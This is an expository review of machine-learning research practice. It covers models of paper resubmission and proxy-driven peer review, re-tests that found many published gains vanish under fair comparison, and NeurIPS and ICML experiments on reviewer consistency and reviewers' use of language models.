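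A weakness of the game is that few authors would submit a paper 14 times. Zhang and colleagues also simulated authors who are unsure how good their papers are and learn from reviews, and some of those authors give up. In both versions, authors do part of the conference's selecting by using their private opinion of a paper to decide whether to submit it. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, make the same point about journals, where an author's choice of where to submit partly reveals how good they think the work is. A large reward for publication weakens this self-selection. Zhang and colleagues take a paper's quality as given, so their game explains why weak papers are resubmitted but not why they were written.

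*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate the careers of thousands of researchers. When the population grew but nobody resubmitted, each active reviewer wrote a little over two reviews, close to the starting level, because newcomers also reviewed. Resubmission without population growth raised this to 6.6. Doubling the number of new papers allowed per project gave simulated university scientists 63–69% more accepted papers, but with a fixed pool of grants, the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39% to 24%. The simulated scientists picked existing arXiv papers to submit instead of doing research, so the simulation cannot show whether people who submit more write worse papers.

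### When papers differ less than the noise in judging them

Reviewers' small mistakes rarely change the outcome when good papers are much better than bad ones. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) examines what happens as a field matures and its papers become more alike, a change it calls signal shrinkage.

In their model each paper has a true value T. Reviewers thoroughly check a share q of papers, for example by running the code, and judge the rest by proxies, which are cheap signs such as a benchmark score or impressive mathematics. A proxy adds an error Δ that has nothing to do with T. The ratio r = Var(Δ)/Var(T) compares the spread of the errors with the spread of true values, and the correlation between a paper's score and its true value is

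ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r).

Suppose proxy errors have a standard deviation of half a percentage point of accuracy. Early in a subfield's life, methods truly differ by about one point, so r = (0.5/1)² = 0.25. Ten years later the easy gains are gone and methods differ by a quarter of a point, so r = (0.5/0.25)² = 4. If q stays at 20%, the correlation between score and true value falls from 0.93 to 0.53, even though reviewers are as careful and authors as honest as before.

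To keep the correlation at 0.9, reviewers would need to check about 3% of papers in the early period and 76% in the later one. These figures are probably too low, because the formula treats every paper as partly checked. The description of the model suggests that reviewers check some papers fully and the rest not at all. In that case, (1 − q) would not be squared, and reviewers would need to check about 6% of papers in the early period and 94% in the later one.

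You and colleagues then ask how an author would divide a fixed amount of effort. A share e goes into work that would survive checking and returns f(e). The rest goes into improving the proxies, for example by tuning for a slightly higher score, and returns (1 − q)γ(1 − e), where q is the share of papers that reviewers check and γ is how effective this polishing is. The author does best where f′(e) = (1 − q)γ. If f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 1, an author puts 75% of the effort into sound work when reviewers check half of all papers, and 55% when they check a tenth. If tools make polishing three times as effective and reviewers still check only a tenth, the author does best by putting no effort into sound work.

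You et al. call this collapse inevitable if checking capacity stays fixed while AI makes it ever easier to produce claims and polish papers. That conclusion relies on assumptions that could easily fail. AI tools may also raise the return on sound work, and if that return and the return on claims and polishing both tripled, authors would divide their effort as before. The collapse to exactly zero also requires that the first hour of sound work has a limited benefit. If a single basic check benefits authors greatly, they will always do some sound work.

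Readers' capacity to check papers can also change. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who can ignore a paper, check it or trust it, depending on the author's reputation. Authors benefit from each paper even if nobody reads it, for example because employers count it, so they write more as writing takes less effort. Readers then run short of time and check only papers by authors with middling reputations, ignoring unknown authors and trusting famous ones. As the effort of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks. But if the time needed to check a paper falls faster than the effort of writing one, the effect reverses and readers check more papers by both unknown and famous authors.

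*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) assumes that reviewers choose how much effort to spend. In this model, a flood of papers written to please reviewers can lead them to check less carefully, which weakens the discouragement against writing such papers.

### Whether machine learning fits the assumptions

Smaldino and McElreath were writing mainly about psychology and biomedicine, and they cite an estimate that researchers try to replicate less than 1% of psychological studies. Replication should be more common in machine learning, where repeating an experiment often means downloading a repository and running it, and where researchers re-run earlier methods to use them as baselines. But an author has little reason to complain when a baseline performs badly, since that makes the new method look better. The fault in the *Informer* forecasting code lasted more than three years although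 many groups ran it. Reporting a failed replication also earns little credit, which is partly why Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a track for such reports. The labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model kept cutting corners even under a penalty of 100 papers' worth of credit, and machine learning has no penalty close to that size.

Machine learning has sometimes had easy and fairly decisive checks. You and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that served for years as a shared test. While methods still differed widely, anyone could use it to tell better ones from worse ones. It became less useful for comparing methods once scores bunched together and researchers had learned to tune for the test. The field may therefore move in and out of the conditions these models describe, one benchmark at a time.

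Authors do not calculate as precisely as the models assume. Lawford cites a survey at a large computer-science conference in which the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, when the true rate was about 25%. Such authors would submit even more than the game predicts, because they would place a paper with a true chance of 5% well above the 7% threshold. But authors seem better at ranking their own papers, which is the skill that makes a cap useful, than at judging their odds. Lawford also cites evidence from ICML that authors' rankings of their submissions predicted later citations better than review scores did.

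Smaldino and McElreath's model requires successful researchers to write more papers each, at the expense of quality, but it does not require them to do so deliberately. Leibel's data on researchers' careers, which do not cover machine learning, show no lasting rise in output per person.

Employers also reward more than paper counts. Suppose the invented researcher's careful paper has a 10% chance of becoming widely used, and a hiring committee values that as much as five ordinary acceptances. The careful strategy is then worth 0.6 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1, more than the 0.9 from quick papers. But if the researcher could instead write two-week papers and have 3.9 accepted a year, a widely used paper would have to be worth more than 33 ordinary ones for the careful strategy to come out ahead. Smaldino and McElreath accept that committees also consider the quality and importance of someone's work, and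 that this may be enough to protect standards in some fields.

The weakest assumption is that quick papers are worse. The 15% and 60% in the worked example are invented, and Smaldino and McElreath build the trade-off between speed and quality into their formulas. But a framework's tested gradient code makes a student both faster and less likely to make mistakes. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) points out that AI tools may also let people finish projects that had good ideas but stalled in execution, so the effect on average quality could go either way. Testing the assumption would require comparing the speed and correctness of many papers, ideally by the same authors, because better researchers may be both faster and more accurate.

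Quick papers can also be sound but trivial. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a model of journals, distinguishes how reliably a journal selects valid papers from how reliably it selects papers worth reading. Extra papers that are correct but marginal can improve the journal's record on validity while making publication a poorer guide to which papers are worth reading. Good authors might add to these marginal papers by submitting minor side projects along with their main work.

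Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026), in *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, describe this kind of harm in software engineering. More than 18% of 280 researchers surveyed had co-authored over 20 papers in three years. In their account, universities count papers at selective conferences, so researchers submit more. The conferences then reject more, which leads to more resubmissions and leaves reviewers with less time. They worry that researchers then have no time to combine their results into larger theories. They compare the outcome to asking for the current version of a program and receiving a pile of separate changes to merge yourself.

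## Experiments that re-test published improvements

Researchers can check whether a published gain in machine learning is real by re-running the new method and its baseline under equal conditions. Since 2017 they have done this for language models, image generators, recommendation systems and several other subfields, and many of the published gains have shrunk or vanished.

### How light tuning creates a gain

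Suppose that a new method is exactly as good as its baseline and that scores for both follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A researcher runs the baseline once, runs the new method 20 times with slightly different settings, and reports the new method's best score. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method will appear to beat the baseline by an average of 1.87 × 0.5 = 0.93 points. Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method will appear to win 20 times out of 21.

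If the researcher also takes the best of five baseline runs, the expected gap falls to 0.35 points. If both methods get 20 runs, it is zero. With 100 runs of the new method and one of the baseline, it is 1.25 points, so a group that can afford more runs can report a larger gain from an equally ineffective idea.

Re-running the winning version with new seeds removes only part of the false gain. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 points from the settings and 0.3 from the seed, which combine to 0.5 (because 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5²). On average, 64% of the winner's lead then comes from better settings and 36% from a lucky seed, so a re-run cuts the lead from 0.93 to about 0.60 points. Using more seeds does not reduce it further. The remaining lead disappears only when somebody tunes the baseline equally hard.

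A fair re-test therefore needs several seeds for each method, equal tuning effort, a strong baseline, and test conditions that favour neither method. For each requirement, re-testers have found published comparisons that did not meet it.

### Too few seeds

Random seeds matter most in reinforcement learning, where chance events early in training affect what a program experiences next. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same method and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different methods, with a p-value of 0.0016.

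The experiment shows that such a difference can arise, but not how often it does. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and putting the five best runs together will nearly always produce a significant result. Henderson and colleagues noted that it was not uncommon to do this in effect, by reporting only the top few of several runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions that several well-known codebases contained code to search for the best seed.

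According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement-learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own paper. Five seeds are rarely enough to detect a small gain. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and five runs of each method, the averages must differ by about 0.73 points to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. An 80% chance of detecting a real gain of half a point requires about 17 runs of each method.

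Results can still vary widely with the random seed. *GzDRL* (2026), which introduces a robot simulator, reports ten training runs on a hovering task. Five runs with the same seed produced matching learning curves, while five that differed only in their seeds produced widely spread ones.

Henderson and colleagues also compared three programs meant to implement the same method, TRPO. With the same settings, the running robot's average score was 1,939 with the original code, 834 with another group's version and 205 with a third. An author who used the third program as a baseline could report a large improvement without improving on TRPO. This discrepancy could not have arisen if every group had run the same program.

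The network's size had similar effects. On a simulated hopping robot, another method, PPO, scored 2,790 with two small layers and 61 with two larger ones. An author who reuses a baseline's settings with a different network may therefore make the baseline perform much worse without noticing.

### Unequal tuning

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, re-tested three networks that predict the next word in a text. The LSTM dates from 1997. The other two, both published in 2016, were the recurrent highway network, which people had designed, and NAS, which a search program had found. Melis and colleagues gave the networks the same number of adjustable weights and used an automatic tuner to try up to thousands of settings.

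Melis and colleagues measured perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the network's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among 60 equally likely words. The table compares their results on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, with earlier published results. All the networks have 24 to 28 million weights.

| Network | Earlier published perplexity | After equal tuning |
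|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The older design went from last place to first. Tuning improved it by about 11 points and the highway network by about 3, probably because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it carefully. Melis and colleagues considered uneven tuning nearly unavoidable, since people spend months adjusting the method they are inventing and much less time on its competitors.

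They also retrained their best networks with new seeds and concluded that a perplexity gap of 1.0 was reliable. By that standard, the LSTM's lead over the highway network is solid, and its 1.4 lead over NAS is modest. On a larger character-prediction task, the LSTM only tied with the highway network, whose published score was slightly better still, perhaps because its inventors had trained it about ten times as long. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. But another group, working in parallel, also got a strong result with an LSTM of the same size, reaching 57.3 on the Penn Treebank.

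In the same year, *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach et al., 2017) examined generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many variants with different training formulas. Lucic and colleagues gave seven of them the same network design, tried 100 random settings for each on four image collections, and retrained the best version of each with 50 seeds.

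No variant was best on all four collections. WGAN GP was far ahead on photographs of celebrities but the worst of the seven on handwritten digits. Rankings also depended on how many settings researchers tried for each variant. When they tried few, the variants looked alike, and a weaker variant could beat a stronger one if they tried more settings for it. Lucic and colleagues concluded that improvements may come more from computing power and tuning than from new algorithms.

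"Are GANs Created Equal?" found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the commonly used version of the original GAN. In the paper's own table, however, WGAN had a better average score than that version on all four datasets. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits and substantial on celebrity faces. At least one of the published ideas may therefore have been a real improvement, though too uneven across datasets to see in a single comparison.

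Britz describes a study in which optimisers other than Adam gave considerably different results when researchers could try more settings. Adam seemed easiest to tune but was not always best. Papers rarely report how many settings their authors tried, so readers usually cannot tell whether a new optimiser did better because of its formula or because of a longer search for good settings.

### Weak baselines

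A baseline can be weak because nobody tuned it or because the researchers chose the wrong one. Weak baselines are best documented in research on recommendation systems, which suggest films, articles or products to users. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched the proceedings of four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that used deep learning to produce lists of recommendations. They asked for any missing code or data, waited 30 days for answers, and could reproduce the results of only seven papers.

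They then tested each of the seven deep-learning methods with the data and scoring rules from its original paper, and compared it with simple methods that the papers had left out or not tuned. Most of these simple methods recommend what similar users liked, or items similar to those a user already likes. Six of the seven deep-learning methods did not consistently beat them.

One deep-learning recommendation method appeared at a leading conference in 2018. On a collection of scientific articles, its top five suggestions included the article the user had chosen 80.7% of the time. Four simple methods, once tuned, scored between 81.2% and 82.3%. On a collection of product reviews, the deep-learning method beat those four but scored only 42%, while recommending the most popular items to everybody scored 54%. The original paper did not report how the baselines were tuned.

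In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues covered more conferences and used stronger baselines. They could reproduce 12 of the 26 papers they found, and simple methods beat eight of those 12. Once they included older methods that learn from data but use no neural networks, only one of the 12 was clearly better than the baselines, and only on one dataset.

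Their conclusion depends partly on the comparison they chose. They compared each new method with the best of a group of baselines, which has the same advantage as the best of 20 runs. On the scientific articles the margin was under two percentage points, so it is safer to conclude that the new method matched the old ones than that it lost to them. But the paper introducing the method had claimed a clear improvement over existing methods, and a tie with tuned nearest-neighbour methods from the 1990s and 2000s is enough to refute that.

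Weak baselines can make a whole series of papers misleading even if each comparison is accurate. Suppose a simple method from 2001 scores 70 when tuned and 64 with its default settings. A 2016 paper introduces a neural network that scores 66, beating the untuned version. In 2017 and 2018, researchers introduce networks that score 67 and 68, but compare them only with earlier neural networks. Each paper reports an improvement, but the tuned 2001 method still outperforms all three networks. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues argue that weak baselines spread this way in recommendation research because researchers often compared new deep-learning methods only with other deep-learning methods.

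Britz quotes a review of papers on pruning, the removal of unneeded weights from a trained network. A quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and half compared it with at most one. No combination of dataset and network appeared in even a third of the papers, so readers could not rank the methods from the published numbers.

### Changed test conditions

A reported gain can also come from how methods are tested. In metric learning, researchers train a network to place similar items close together, such as two photographs of the same bird species. Papers from 2006 to 2019 reported steadily rising accuracy. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) re-implemented the methods, compared them under the same conditions, and found that the trend was "a relatively flat line", in a passage quoted by Britz.

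This is partly because many authors had tuned their methods on the test set. Some programs measured test accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value, which is another way to pick the best of many partly random results. Researchers normally make such decisions using a separate part of the data, the validation set, and use the test set only once.

Reusing a test set does not always do so much damage. Britz also cites work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used image benchmarks, which found that years of competition on the same test photographs had not led to diminishing accuracy on new ones. The harm probably depends on how much the methods really differ. If the differences are as small as they seem to be in metric learning, even a little selection on the test set can determine the ranking.

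Changing the surrounding program can have a similar effect. Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, re-tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They built each change into the same Google program, kept the other settings fixed, and held either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly constant where they could. They trained every version on web text and tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. For translation, they trained each version from scratch on translated sentences.

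Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor, such as a different function inside a layer, or made the network larger or slower. Other helpful changes had been developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the test. They suspected that many gains depend on details of the original code and disappear when somebody rebuilds the method elsewhere.

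The invented student could have been misled this way even if her measurement was accurate. Her 80 lines might raise the score in the forked repository because they suit its training schedule, but do nothing in another group's program. She could run 100 seeds there without finding out. Narang and colleagues recommend testing a change in several unrelated programs and on a wide range of tasks.

### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

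In early 2025 many groups were trying to improve the reasoning of small language models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested many of the resulting models on mathematics problems.

AIME 2024, a popular benchmark taken from an American school competition, has only 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model's score can change a lot from one attempt to the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that changing the setting that controls this randomness could shift the score by up to 15 points, and switching computer clusters could shift it by up to 8. Papers had used different settings and scoring programs, and between one and 64 attempts.

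The researchers tested all the models with one scoring program on one kind of machine. They averaged ten attempts on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones, and picked the best settings for each model. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of problems solved, for models that started from the same small version of DeepSeek's R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
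|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The gains of 10–15% reported for the Open-RS models nearly vanished in the re-test. The original results were averages over 32 attempts, so too few attempts cannot be the whole explanation. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR was a robust improvement on the starting model.

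That conclusion is harsher than their own numbers support. They illustrate it by showing that the new models' scores fall within the range of the starting model's single attempts, but those scores are averages of ten attempts, which vary much less than single attempts. If single attempts have a standard deviation of about 5 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 2.2. STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is more than two and a half times that, and FastCuRL's 4.7-point lead on AIME 2025 is about twice that. With so many models and benchmarks, a few leads this large will occur by luck, but FastCuRL was ahead on all six benchmarks.

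Two familiar problems, tuning to the test and weak baselines, also reappeared. The first affected LIMR, which was trained from a mathematics model that solved 20.7% of AIME 2024 and 8.7% of AIME 2025. LIMR solved 30.7% and 7.8%, so it improved only on the older problems. The second affected a raw model whose score on MATH500 rose from 64% to 79% with reinforcement learning. The raw model's developers had already released a version that reached 83% through ordinary instruction training.

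Supervised fine-tuning held up much better. In this method a model learns from worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. Models trained this way beat the instruction-trained model they started from on nearly every benchmark, often by a wide margin, and the gains carried over to AIME 2025.

The seeds in this re-test controlled only how a finished model chose its answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not train the models again, so they measured whether each released model was better than its starting point. Training with the same recipe and a new seed might produce a better or worse model.

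Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the study by Narang and colleagues with newer ideas and larger networks. They tested 19 changes to a standard language model with 1.2 billion weights, training each version on the same 23 billion pieces of text with identical settings. They measured each version's average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Across three runs of the unaltered model, this average had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points.

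Compared with that variation, six changes looked better than the baseline, six looked worse and seven were indistinguishable from it. But 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 0.62), so Zhao and colleagues divided the threshold by 19, the standard Bonferroni correction. Only two improvements, HybridNorm and Softpick, passed. HybridNorm then broke down during training in all three attempts with a network of 3 billion weights. Softpick stayed nearly one point ahead of the baseline.

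Even those two improvements are less certain than they look, because three runs give a very rough estimate of variation. HybridNorm had only one run at the smaller size, and a test that accounts for the rough estimate gives a p-value of about 0.11, far above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. Softpick had three runs, and its p-value of 0.005 is also above the threshold.

Several of these changes probably do help a little, though no single test at the smaller size could prove it. At 3 billion weights, Zhao and colleagues tested seven of the changes that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size, and all seven beat it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They had only one baseline run at 3 billion weights, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look good. But even 0.9 points is more than four times the standard deviation they had measured at the smaller size, so luck is an unlikely explanation.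 The ranking of the seven changed almost completely between the two sizes, so a researcher who used the smaller network to choose the best one would have chosen badly.

Authors were therefore still comparing methods under unequal conditions in 2025 and 2026, as they had in 2017, and reporting gains that others could not reproduce. Some reporting had improved, since several makers of reasoning models averaged results over 16 or more attempts. In *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, Qiu (2026) argues from experience, without new measurements, that image processing has the same sources of false gains, including tuning effort, random variation and familiarity with the test set.

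### Whether the re-tests are fair

Researchers probably choose to re-test results where they suspect a problem. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reduced this bias by including every paper that met their criteria, but they chose the subfield first and could test only the papers with working code. Zhao and colleagues state that the 19 changes they tested are neither a complete list nor a random sample. Nobody has re-tested a random sample of all machine-learning papers, so we cannot estimate from these studies what share of published gains is unsupported.

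Published re-tests may overstate the problem, because re-testers also need publications and a study that confirmed every gain in a subfield would be less interesting than one that found failures. Few re-tests exist, because such work earns little credit. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, in which the winners' gains were in several cases smaller than the noise in the evaluation. This suggests that the problem is not limited to the subfields that re-testers chose.

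The most serious objection is that re-testers may handle the new methods badly, because someone testing 40 methods does not know which settings matter for each one as its inventor does. Re-testers have answered this in different ways. Melis et al. and Lucic et al. tuned every method equally. Ferrari Dacrema et al. used the inventors' code and, with one exception, their reported settings. Narang et al. and Zhao et al. used one set of settings for every method.

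Fixed settings are the hardest of these to defend, because people have usually refined the standard settings for the standard network, which gives the baseline a hidden advantage. Narang and colleagues tested this objection on one method, the Universal Transformer. Its loss on web text held out from training was 2.40, against the baseline's 2.18. They tried 25 other configurations, and two improved on the original result. The best reached 2.27, closing more than half the gap. They also asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. Narang and colleagues add that a really useful change should work without special tuning. That is a reasonable standard for someone choosing a network to use, but a poor reason to dismiss an idea that needs different settings.

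Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness. One method they tested, HyperConnections, had worked for its inventors in a much larger network, but the shared program could not accommodate the full version. The reduced version they used did worse than the baseline, which is weak evidence against the original idea.

Each experimental design has its own bias, but all of them led to similar conclusions. Poor tuning of new methods cannot explain the recommendation results, because the inventors had chosen nearly all the settings themselves. A tuned LSTM outperformed newer networks that had been through the same tuner, so an advantage for standard settings cannot explain that result.

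### Small changes that held up

Re-tests have also confirmed gains, and some of the best came from very small changes. Melis and colleagues switched off individual features of their best networks to see what each contributed. Many language models have one table of numbers for the words they read and another for the words they predict. Using a single table for both, a change of a few lines of code, improved the LSTM's perplexity by about five or six points. That was more than the gap between the LSTM and either newer design in the same experiment.

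SwiGLU was the clearest success among the 40 changes Narang and colleagues tested. It alters one step inside each layer of a Transformer. The usual step multiplies its input x by a table of weights and passes the result through a fixed function. SwiGLU computes two such products, F₁(x) and F₂(x), passes the second through a smooth function σ, and multiplies the results entry by entry, giving F₁(x) ⊙ σ(F₂(x)). With the same number of weights and the same speed, it lowered the loss early in training from 2.182 to 2.127. The standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.005, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop. The average score on a set of language-understanding tests rose from 71.7 to 76.0.

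One reason for caution was that Noam Shazeer, who had proposed SwiGLU, was also one of the re-testers. But other groups have since adopted it independently. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues described it as part of the standard design of Meta's Llama models and several other families, and they used it in their baseline. SwiGLU was a small change, so a reviewer who judged it by size would have seen a typical incremental paper.

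Softpick is an even smaller change that takes one line of code. A Transformer gives each earlier word a weight that sets its influence on the current one. Softpick subtracts 1/n from each weight, where n is the number of words, and replaces any negative result with zero. It was the only change that passed Zhao and colleagues' filters at both sizes, though the statistical doubts already described apply to this result.

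Qiu makes a similar point about image restoration. An improvement of 0.1 decibels, a tiny step on the usual quality scale, can be valuable if it is reproducible in a demanding, controlled comparison, but worthless if it comes from unreported extra data, computing or tuning. The quality of the comparison is a much better guide to whether an incremental paper is sound than the size of the change or the gain.

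### What re-tests can say about copied code

These experiments test whether comparisons support the gains that authors claimed. None of them measured how much of a paper's code came from someone else's repository, so they cannot show whether gains are less reliable in papers built on copied code than in papers with original code.

The cases suggest that copying code could make comparisons either more or less reliable. A student who forks a repository and uses its unaltered network as a baseline keeps its tuned settings, so she is less likely to compare her method with a badly tuned reimplementation. The three versions of TRPO, which scored from 205 to 1,939, show the risk of reimplementing a baseline. But if the repository reports the best test score seen during training, as some metric-learning programs did, she copies that practice too. And if she moves the network to a new dataset, such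 as photographs of retinas, she would have to tune the baseline for it herself, with as many runs as she gives her own 80 lines of code.

An unsupported gain may still be real. The student's half-point gain could come from a good idea that she tested badly, and the seven changes that did well at 3 billion weights suggest that some published ideas are also good but badly tested. Readers of the original papers could not have told these ideas apart from the ones that did nothing.

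## Experiments on peer review and trials of submission limits

Many of the papers whose gains disappeared in re-tests had passed peer review. Reviewers rarely re-run experiments, so they had little chance of catching a lucky seed or an untuned baseline. They might still tell strong papers from weak ones by other signs. Conferences have tested this by sending the same papers to two sets of reviewers.

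### One paper, two committees

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each of these papers to two separate committees. By 2021 the conference was receiving more than five times as many papers, and researchers complained that its decisions had become noisier, so that year's chairs repeated the experiment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the first trial, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares them with the results of the second.

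| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had drawn lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have if they had accepted the same number of papers at random. Even so, the other committee would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it rests on only 87 acceptances, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to 62%. The similar result from 2021 makes it much more believable, and suggests that the conference's growth did not make its decisions noticeably noisier.

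Some of these disagreements were mild. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs about papers that had split the committees. In 48% of the answers, the chairs described the paper as borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found a wrong proof or a close earlier paper that the other had missed. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts.

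The experiment also led a few authors to tell the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only to the more favourable set of reviewers, which may have widened the gap between the committees.

Judging by the 2021 data, stricter conferences seem to choose papers less reliably. The committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for the most prominent talks and agreed on only three of them. If they had accepted about a third of the papers instead of 23%, the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected would have fallen to 43%.

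These trials don't cover the years since 2021. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated the noise in ICLR reviewing from 134,912 public reviews of papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. Huang separated the part of each score that a paper's reviewers shared from the part particular to one reviewer, then simulated two new committees for every paper. The two committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no reliable upward trend while submissions grew 24-fold. These estimates are probably a little low, because the public scores date from after discussion had brought the reviewers' opinions closer together. With four reviewers per paper, Huang's method gave a disagreement rate of 21.9%, compared with 26.6% in the NeurIPS 2021 trial among papers that authors did not withdraw.

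### Scores and later citations

Two committees can agree and still choose poor papers, so Cortes and Lawrence also counted the citations that the 2014 submissions had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

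Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Selection may explain part of this difference, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations are also a poor guide to correctness, since a paper that reports a false gain can be cited hundreds of times as a baseline.

NeurIPS also asked reviewers to mark each paper as either different enough to have a major impact or "incremental and unlikely to have much impact". The marks had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations. The two committees agreed less on these marks (a correlation of 0.27) than on overall scores (0.55).

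Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. They did not want to remove this subjectivity entirely, because reviewers will sometimes err and it is better that they don't all reject the same kind of paper. But they warned employers against judging individuals by counts of papers at top conferences, especially early-career researchers, who have too few papers for luck to even out. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) counters that employers will look for some signal regardless of such advice, so it is better to make publication a more accurate one.

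### Why it pays to try again

If reviewers made no errors, every conference would reject a paper below the standard. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment can be used to estimate how much errors change this. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. If each score is the sum of a paper's quality (what qualified reviewers would think of it on average) and a random error, quality accounts for 58.6% of the variance in scores and error for the other 41.4%. If quality and error also follow bell curves and each committee accepts the top 22.7% of papers, the committees will disagree on about 22% of papers, close to the 23.0% that NeurIPS observed. The table uses the same assumptions to estimate a paper's chances of acceptance.

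| Quality of the paper | Accepted at the first attempt | Accepted within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 25% of submissions | 2% | 7% |
| Better than 50% | 12% | 32% |
| Better than 75% | 36% | 74% |
| Better than 90% | 64% | 95% |

Without errors, only the paper in the last row would be accepted. With them, an average paper has a 12% chance per attempt, or about one chance in three over three conferences, which the invented student could try within nine months. That 12% is well above the 7% at which resubmission became worthwhile in Zhang and colleagues' model.

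Resubmission also corrects mistaken rejections. Under these assumptions, a paper better than 90% of submissions still has a 36% chance of rejection at its first conference, and the field would lose it if it couldn't be resubmitted. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore advise authors not to let a rejection discourage them too much. Cortes and Lawrence found 427 of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 in other venues, including 72 at AAAI, whose next deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions.

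### Reviewers who use language models

Noise in peer review might change now that many reviewers use AI. ICML 2026 let authors insist on reviewers who used no language model. For 16,877 papers, authors accepted a looser rule, under which reviewers could use one to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Dudík and colleagues moved a random tenth of these papers to the stricter rule. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer.

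In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned willing reviewers to one rule or the other. Across 940 papers that received both kinds of review, scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

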